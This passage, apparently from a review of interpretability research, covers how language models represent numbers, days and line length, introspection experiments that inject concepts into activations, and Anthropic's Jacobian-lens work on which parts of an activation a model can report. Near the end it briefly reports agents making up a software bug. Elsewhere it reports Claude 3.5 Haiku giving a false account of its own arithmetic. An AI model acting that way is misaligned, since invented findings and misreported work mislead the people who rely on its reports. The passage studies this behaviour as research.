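| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Its last two digits are 42 |

The activations contain cosines and sines, not angles, but a standard identity gives the cosine of the sum:

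cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For the circle of period 10, this is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72°. The other circles are useful because 42 and 43 are only 3.6° apart on the last one, so a little noise could make one look like the other, while on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replacing that number's activation, and measuring how much the score of the right answer rose. Inserting the correct number's activation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting the helix formula's approximation of it raised the score by 7.21. A standard compression of the activation to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial formula by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

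In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the model uses identities like the one above, but could not isolate the step that combines the helices.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, narrowed the search in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, divided into groups that each handle one period. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. When they removed just the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

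People can describe this scheme, whether or not a model would mention any of it if asked how it adds. "Odd or even" and "last digit" are everyday descriptions of two of the circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the whole scheme to decimal digits. The full arrangement has no short name, but it can be written as a one-line formula.

The helix formula doesn't capture everything about how the models store numbers. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the standard compression raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse on division by 5 and on a simple equation. The activations therefore contain further structure that matters for these tasks.

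### Circles, curves and triangles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also presents evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues have since revised this account for Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The circle is present where the model reads "August" and again near the end, but apparently not where it computes the sum.

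English has no name for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so the points between days on a circle look like promising examples of states without words. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these points carry any meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. One possibility was that they represent the time of day. Mentioning a time shifted the activation toward a neighbouring day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of equal size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

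Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations toward the centre of the circle, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This supports Grindrod's doubt that a meaningful feature lies halfway between any two others, but only for one concept with discrete values. A continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. The seven states have names, and "a circle in calendar order" describes their arrangement.

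Line length varies almost continuously. Some text has a fixed maximum width, and a model can only predict its line breaks by tracking how much of the line is already filled. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a twisting curve. The curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and ten features cover it in overlapping stretches. For example, one feature fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

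The model represents the line's width on a similar curve. Parts of its attention mechanism rotate one curve against the other so that their dot product is large near the end of the line. Researchers could change where Haiku broke a line by replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation. "Characters since the last line break" adequately describes what the first curve represents, and readers can use that description without understanding the curve's twists. Whether the count affects the model's answers may still depend on the question.

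T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a replication on open models, reports that automatic labels for counting features often omit the features' role in counting. A tally of undescribed features could therefore include part of a well-understood curve.

Other shapes represent uncertainty. Suppose a machine with three internal states produces a sequence of tokens. An observer who sees only the tokens can give each state a probability, such as 70%, 20% and 10%, and update the probabilities after every token. Each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes small transformers trained on such sequences. A linear projection of their activations closely matched the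 predicted fractal.

Later work looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a model read series of numbers drawn from a distribution, its activations formed one curve as the mean varied and a second, perpendicular curve as the spread varied. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies structure that forms while a model reads its prompt.

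A point in the triangle can be described in words, such as "70% likely to be in the first state", and the overall shape with mathematics. But describing a point in words requires knowing what the corners stand for. The researchers knew this in these experiments because they chose the hidden machine or the distribution. If a model formed its own triangle while reading ordinary text, the corners might be states that nobody has named.

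### Several dictionaries for one concept

An SAE can represent a circle or curve, but only by dividing it among entries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways this can happen. In capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the space that contains the whole shape. In shattering, different entries cover different regions of the shape. Dilution lies between these two, with many redundant and overlapping entries.

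Suppose the days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so an SAE could reconstruct every day from four entries, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. An entry pointing at Monday would fire at strength 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday. A second SAE could rotate the axes by any angle, and its entries would respond to different groups of days. A third could have seven entries, one for each day. All three would reconstruct the circle perfectly, but only the third would have entries with obvious names.

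This ambiguity helps explain why retrained SAEs learn different features. It also makes automatic descriptions unreliable, because an entry may have no clear meaning apart from its group. Bhalla and colleagues warn that describing entries one at a time might yield no meaning or a spurious one. In SAEs of five designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, they found mostly dilution. For example, among the entries that responded to calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others indicated the decade.

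*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct even a single direction if two or more dictionary entries may fire together. Two entries can deviate from the direction on opposite sides, so that their perpendicular components cancel when the SAE adds them. The entries of one such SAE can be almost perpendicular to those of another. An entry that deviates far from the direction could easily look like a feature with no name, when it is one of two entries that together represent an ordinary feature.

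The remedy is to describe groups of entries. Bhalla and colleagues found that direction is a poor guide to which entries belong together, since entries for different parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. They instead looked at which entries fire together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labelled examples. It also revealed a group they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

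### Why published examples have descriptions

Most of these cases began with a property that people could already state. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew which number each prompt contained, the days have a known order, and researchers had designed the three-state machines themselves. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric approach is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to express as numbers. They made little progress at first because they trained probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, and later found the right quantities through the features of a trained dictionary.

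The examples therefore show that models use states that people can describe only at length or in mathematics. Every successful analysis ends with a description, so the examples are not evidence that models use concepts people cannot describe.

Published explanations of strange curves are weak evidence that concepts without natural-language counterparts are rare. A team that finds a curve it can't explain has little to publish, so the literature might look much the same whether unexplained curves were rare or common.

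Searches that don't start from a known property reduce this selection effect. One such search found the group for measurement error, which could be described in a phrase, but Bhalla and colleagues may have chosen to present it because they could explain it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in a model trained on ordinary text. Only one candidate had support from both predictions and interventions, and that result is preliminary. To estimate how often descriptions fail, researchers would have to choose the groups before trying to describe any of them, then report both failures and successes.

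## Asking a model about a chosen direction in its activations

If nobody can describe a direction, researchers have no name for it to use in a question to the model. Ji-An's labelling test uses examples instead. Similarly, a child can learn from examples which paintings a parent likes, even if neither can say what the paintings have in common.

### Labels taken from activations

Ji-An built this test from 1,200 short first-person accounts of morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. Half of them served to find directions, and the other half supplied the sentences for the test. Each sentence gets its label in three steps:

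1. Average the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens in the sentence. Call the result h.
2. Compute the dot product a = w · h, where w is the chosen direction.
3. Give the sentence the label 1 if a is above the median for that direction, and 0 otherwise.

The median divides the sentences in half, so guessing is right about half the time. The prompt describes the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain", and the model has to work out what determines the score. Each sentence follows the instruction "Say something", which gives no hint about the direction.

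One of the directions came from logistic regression, which here finds the direction that best separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. This morality direction has an obvious meaning. The others were principal components. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are found without regard to meaning, and most barely overlapped with the morality direction. Ji-An takes this to suggest that they have no clear meaning, though a direction unrelated to morality could still track something familiar, such as sentence length.

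The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy improved with more labelled examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose quickly for the morality direction and levelled off higher than for the principal components. Among the principal components, the model did substantially better on early ones, which account for more of the variance, than on late ones. Accuracy also differed between layers in ways that neither meaning nor variance could explain.

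Ji-An compared these results with an ideal observer, a linear classifier that receives the activations themselves. The classifier was much more accurate than the model, so the activations contained information that the model did not turn into correct labels.

Ji-An found that models can report only a small space of directions, and a second task gave a similar result for control. In this task, Ji-An prompted models to shift their activations along a chosen component. The prompts affected the chosen component more than they affected the others on average for components 1 to 32, but not for components 128 to 512. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B can control somewhere between 32 and 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in its activations, though the number it can report may be different.

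If a model learned the labels for a nameless component by using its activations, it would be reporting a state that it cannot name, but researchers would learn very little from the report. The label "1" means that the state is strong in a particular sentence, which they already knew from the activations. They would learn only that the model has access to the state.

### Whether the model uses its activations or the sentence

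The model may instead be inferring the labels from the sentences, for example by giving every kind act the same label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires what philosophers call privileged access. By the paper's definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity, the model can use that encoding, and an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably infer the quantity.

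Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether Ji-An's task requires such access. They shuffled the morality labels before running logistic regression, which produced a direction with no systematic connection to morality. Labels based on this direction still depend on the activations, so a model that could monitor any direction should be able to learn them. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

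Then they tried to predict the principal-component labels without the model's later computations. They trained probes on the lists of numbers that tokens start with, before any layer has combined information from different words. The probes did at least as well as the models when given the same number of examples.

These results show that a model could succeed at Ji-An's task without access to its later activations, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have had access. The arbitrary direction is also an unfair test of whether a model can report a state it has no words for. There is no reason to think the model uses that direction, and it probably accounts for little of the variance, which is the kind of component that models in Ji-An's experiment had trouble reporting. A fairer test would use an SAE feature that affects the model's output and that several describers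 have failed to describe. It would also use sentences whose labels a probe cannot predict from the tokens. Ji-An mentions SAE features as a possible extension.

Another approach is to change the activations but not the text. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that included a false answer, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (the correct answer is Paris). They measured how strongly the false and correct answers were each present in the activations and sorted the strengths into low, medium and high. After 30 labelled examples, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct label for new factual questions 42–48% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 46–54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

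Next, they inserted an activation that encoded the false answer. The text had not changed, but Gemma now rated that answer's strength as high for 47% of questions, up from 17%. A model that relied only on a pattern in the text should have given the same ratings as before.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have been estimating the label from the names in each question. A probe given only two of these names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels with 48–57% accuracy. The probe had an advantage because it learned from 450 questions while the models saw 30, but its accuracy does show that the names alone carry much of the information. If the model was relying on the names, inserting "London" into its activations could distort its estimate, much as mentioning London again in the text might. The ratings would then change even if the model were not monitoring its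 own state.

Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so that the text could not provide clues. After each turn, the models received a score that they were supposed to maximise. A hidden probe calculated this score from the activations, for example from how positive the sentence appeared to be. Since the words could not change, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations. In four Llama and Qwen models, the probe's reading for positive sentiment rose over time, but it also rose when the score rewarded negative sentiment or was random. The differences between these conditions were small, and inconsistent across models and datasets. However, the experiment tests control as well as access, and a model might be able to detect a state that it cannot change.

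### Injecting a direction

Researchers can inject a direction into a model's activations to create a state that they know is present and that the text doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To find a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

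A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words. *Latent Introspection*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, avoids this problem by never letting the model write while the injection is active.

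At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it answer "yes" more often.

The random directions are the closest these experiments come to states without names. Opus 4.1 did not detect them at the strengths that worked best for concepts. When Lindsey scaled them to match concept directions at two to four times those strengths, the model detected 9 out of 100. It detected reversed concept directions, which also have no obvious meaning, about as well as the originals if they were strong enough.

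The model was asked what these nameless injections were about, and it gave answers such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these answers up, but that it may really have detected the injections. A model can thus correctly report that something is present but misidentify it. If a researcher asks it to name a state that has no name, it may answer with an ordinary word, which the researcher might take as a description.

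### Why detection and naming can come apart

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this gap in Gemma 3 27B. In the layers soon after the injection, they found features that respond to disturbances in many directions. These features suppress later ones that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The model can detect a direction it has no word for because the circuit that produces "yes" works without identifying the concept.

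This separation also makes naming a poor test of detection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores the two separately in more than 87,000 injection trials on Qwen and Llama models. It classifies each claim of detection as correct, wrong or vague, with "vague" meaning that the model reports an injection but doesn't specify a concept. In Singh and colleagues' summary of this line of criticism, models detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word. If no words exist for a state, a vague answer would be the most accurate one a model could give.

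Models still seem to detect concepts more readily when they are easy to put into words. Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into those that Gemma detected fairly often and those it usually missed, and found the direction that separates the two groups. Concepts further toward the detected side tended to be more verbalisable (rank correlation 0.61). If the same holds for states the model forms by itself, those without words will be among the hardest to detect.

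Researchers also disagree about what a model should answer when they inject a random direction. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) counted "no injection detected" as the right answer, because noise has no meaning, while Lindsey counted noticing a random direction as detection. Rivera and Africa's standard suits a model that is supposed to detect meaningful concepts, but it would work badly for finding states without words. A model trained to ignore every direction that seemed meaningless might learn to ignore some that merely have no name.

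### False alarms

A model's report of an injection is informative only if the model rarely reports one when nothing was injected. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, reported an injection in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The assistant version had no false alarms, but at a moderate injection strength it detected only 11% of injections. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 64% and false alarms to 7%. Training the model to refuse requests, or to deny having thoughts, may therefore have suppressed correct reports as well as false ones.

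Whether a false alarm rate of 7% is acceptable depends on how common the state is. If 10 trials in 1,000 contained an injection, the altered model would detect about 6 and give about 72 false alarms, so only 8% of its positive reports would be correct. In most of these experiments, half the trials contain an injection, but nobody knows how often a state without words would occur in normal use.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 20% of its answers were yes with no injection and 42% were yes with one. Only two of the 50 answers given under injection suggested awareness of the injected concept.

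In some models, injecting a direction just makes "yes" more likely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B's answers about injected thoughts with its answers to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, a general shift toward "yes" explained the whole increase in reported injections. But Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues found pairs of exactly opposite directions in Gemma that both triggered detection. This could not happen if detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the model along a single "yes" direction.

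Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections in particular or anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real one and in 49% of trials with the strange prompt. In another version, the model could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Under one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of real injections and attributed 38% to the prompt.

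A model could pass this test without monitoring its states in any rich sense. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report an alteration whenever an activation was unusually large. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also changes activations while keeping the text fixed, but its findings support the more optimistic view that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how that information appears in the answer.

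A mechanism that detects disturbances would be of limited use for finding states that have no words for them. An injected direction stands out because it does not fit the rest of the computation. A state that the model formed in training and uses routinely would be part of normal processing, so a model could detect injections very well and still never report that state.

### How Claude explains its own addition

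Researchers can also compare a model's account of an ordinary calculation with the mechanisms that produced the answer, without creating an artificial state. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model used several mechanisms to add 36 and 59 correctly, including one that Ji-An calls "sum-near-92". But when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

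The model's explanation was wrong because it lacked access to the mechanism, not because it lacked the words. Ordinary English can describe what it had done ("Estimate that the sum is near 92"), and people can also describe the helix that other models use for addition. A new word for the mechanism would therefore not have made the explanation correct. The model's answer probably came from the many texts in which people explain how to add.

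The same model did report its intermediate steps correctly when it calculated 5 times the square root of 0.64, rounded down. But the expression already specifies those steps (take the root, multiply by 5 and round down), so a model could describe them correctly by reading the question, without access to its internal computation.

Ji-An suggests that labelled examples could test how well a model can report a mechanism like the one for sums near 92. Researchers could label sums by how strongly the mechanism responds and ask the model to label new ones. But a model that can add could learn these labels from the numbers alone. To test whether the model has access to the mechanism itself, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the mechanism without changing the numbers, then check whether the model's label changes even when its answer does not.

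## Which part of an activation reaches the model's words

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. Its activations contained the steps it had used, but those steps did not shape its explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), researchers at Anthropic presented a method for finding the part of an activation that can shape such answers. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also related their results to theories of consciousness, but a model could have states it can report whether or not it experiences anything.

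### The Jacobian lens

Suppose someone adds a small list of numbers δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position, then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The researchers computed it for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, then averaged over the passages and over all pairs of positions:

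J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, t and t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as a final activation, which means rescaling it and multiplying it by the model's output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-probability tokens are the ones that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens direction for one token in the vocabulary.

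The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different passages. Suppose a direction represents Spain. Strengthening it might make "Madrid" more likely in a passage about capitals and "peseta" more likely in one about old currencies. Averaging over many passages mostly removes these specific effects but keeps the general tendency to make "Spain" more likely, because that tendency recurs across passages.

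Older lenses also turn activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies W_U directly, without J_ℓ, which works in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer rather than the steps leading to it. For one question whose answer is "red", it shows "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens first shows "Mars", an intermediate step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws the same contrast between estimating the next token and measuring an activation's influence on what the model writes.

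*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that averaging over all later positions adds noise, because a change at one position strongly affects only some of them. The lens worked significantly better when it used only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects. In the same analysis, the lens favoured words the model was about to use, so it may miss a state whose influence comes much later.

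### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of the lens directions can produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few lens directions, usually at most 25, can produce when added together with positive strengths. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the rest is what remains after subtracting that point.

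If the three directions in the earlier triangle example were lens directions and only one could be used at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the centre. The point in the J-space closest to the activation (0.6, 0.8) would be (0.6, 0), on the ray along (1, 0). That point accounts for 36% of the activation's squared length, and the other 64% lies outside the J-space. If two directions could be used together, the J-space would fill the plane and nothing would lie outside it. How much of an activation lies outside the J-space therefore depends on how many directions the researchers allow and which tokens are in the vocabulary.

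In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of activations never explained more than 10% of their variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Its contents were readable from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. In the first third, it shows noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails there.

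### Swapping what the model reports

To test whether the J-space matters for what the model reports, the researchers needed concept directions that did not come from the lens, so they made them using Lindsey's method from the injection experiments. They split each direction into a J-space part, made from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

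They then extended the soccer-to-rugby swap to fourteen categories, each time replacing the model's chosen item with one that had not been among its ten most likely answers. They scaled all the changes to the same size. The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space parts, 5% when they swapped only the remainders, and 88% when they swapped the lens directions themselves.

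Even the 5% depended on the J-space. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens readings at their original values, so that later layers could not rebuild the new concept in the J-space. In their version of the injected-thought experiment, the J-space part produced reports of the injected concept almost as often as pure lens directions did, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

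The difference between the two parts partly results from the method. The lens picks out directions by their effect on tokens, so the part of a concept made up of lens directions should be good at changing which token the model produces. But the method did not guarantee that such a small part would be enough, or that the rest would contribute almost nothing.

The researchers also found that one route by which this part reaches an answer is through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A few heads are especially good at copying lens directions. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of heads by this measure, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not lower the rate. Switching off the top 1% changed the model's next-token prediction at only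 5% of positions, so the model could still write normally.

### Intermediate steps in reasoning

The evidence from reasoning is stronger, because the definition of the lens doesn't require a model to reason with the states it can report. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, similar swaps produced the new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

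The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer and bypass the reasoning. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

They repeated the two-part split with directions averaged over varied prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. The table shows these results alongside those for report, where success only required the new item to reach the top five.

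| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer first in two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the work, including Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda describes trying to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Swapping what the model would report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Tests with other languages and misspelled words worked, but tests with rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the three made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model. In two-step questions,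 swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, but it is unclear from the replication how well the reasoning results hold for other models.

Other people have made the lens easy to try. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers it for the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Its top result for Qwen on the question about legs is "spiders". *JLence* is a version written from scratch that runs on a single Mac.

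Even where the lens works, it shows the results of steps, not how the model carried them out. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its top lens readings were 21, then 42, then 49, but these don't show how it added 4 and 17. Haiku's false account of its own addition concerned this kind of detail.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step computations, and that people often make up explanations for the rest. In some experiments, for example, people justify a choice they did not make. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, but say that researchers have not yet documented it well enough.

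### Information a model uses without reporting it

The part-of-speech example showed that a model can use information it is not disposed to mention. The researchers also tested this with eight passages in different languages, none of which named its own language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. The model then called the passage French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in its language, and gave the franc as the old currency. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

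"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence in the lens does not show that the model is using it. The swap did not change the activations for the passage itself, and the model could presumably use those to continue in Spanish. The same information was available when the model had to name the language, but its answer matched the swapped-in word.

In the second test, the information did not appear in the lens until a question required it. The model read eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When asked to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote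 a number.

The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence on their own, since a swap can do little when the directions are barely active. Together with the missing numbers, they suggest that the model breaks lines using a count stored in some other form. The twisting curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such form. Researchers who looked for line length only in the lens while the model was writing would have found nothing, and might have concluded that the model did not represent it.

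The J-space can also contain something that conflicts with the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded, although it did respond to real Python code. An answer drawn from the J-space might therefore describe what someone has told the model to think about a text rather than how the model is processing it.

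To test more broadly what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed most of it by deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Scores barely changed for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

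Some words appear in the J-space but not in the model's output, such as "fake" and "fictional" in the safety tests. In another experiment, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing the option it liked less, such as lower food prices over animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose.

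Training can change which words appear in the lens. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an honest reflection when someone interrupted a task to ask for one. In later tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. On a set of tasks where an agent had made up a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 of the related lens directions raised it to 0.22. Training a model to write certain things can therefore change what it represents internally when it isn't writing them, at least for concepts that already have words.

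### How much the J-space holds

At a typical position, about 25 lens directions are active beyond what chance would produce. These may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several directions can express the same one. For example, after the model read "shark", its lens contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine", which probably express one idea together.

To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked after each comma which ones were in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were present, with one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, almost the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. These results support Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that counting tokens exaggerated the number of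 contents. They had also suggested that the J-space might be better understood as holding a single state of mind.

The J-space could also hold an idea that has no single word, by combining the directions for several words. But the lens only lists words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from one thought about how many legs spiders have, or from separate thoughts about each. A reader who sees familiar words may not realise that together they express an unfamiliar idea.

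### Whether the rest is without words

At least 90% of the variance in activations lies outside the J-space, but lying there is not enough to make a state wordless. By the measure above, about 93% of the direction for a typical concept also lies outside the J-space, and this includes concepts as easy to name as France. The part outside the J-space may encode what the model knows about France, or help it process text about France, without inclining the model to say "France".

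The researchers found the same pattern in SAE features. They measured how strongly each feature's direction concentrates on a few lens directions, then set aside features that simply push the model to output a particular token. At the layer with the highest share, about 15% of the features in the dictionary passed the threshold for belonging to the J-space. One of these responds to numerical limits and ranges, and its top tokens include "limit" in several languages.

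Features that clearly fell outside included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, one for the variable in a loop that counts down, and one for section headings in academic papers. The researchers say that features of this kind encode "no nameable concept", but these three are easy to describe. They lack only a single token that the model tends to say when they are active. Three examples cannot show how many of the other features are as easy to describe, so some of those may still have no description in words.

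States without words could also be inside the J-space. At some positions, the researchers could make no sense of the top tokens. They don't know whether the cause was noise in the average, a concept with no one-token name, or something real that they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens. These positions would be a good place to look for states without words, because the activation is at least near the part that can affect an answer.

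The lens may also miss some states that a model reasons with. In one experiment, researchers used different questions about the same concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped that concept for another. Ordinary swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them by directions that don't match the words for them. The second explanation would fit the helix that other models use to represent numbers.

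The model's feed-forward layers show a further sign of such a mismatch. They amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but in the first layers where the J-space has readable contents, they amplify some SAE features even more than lens directions. The researchers take this to mean that those features lie closer to the directions the model uses for reasoning, while lens directions are approximations tied to single tokens.

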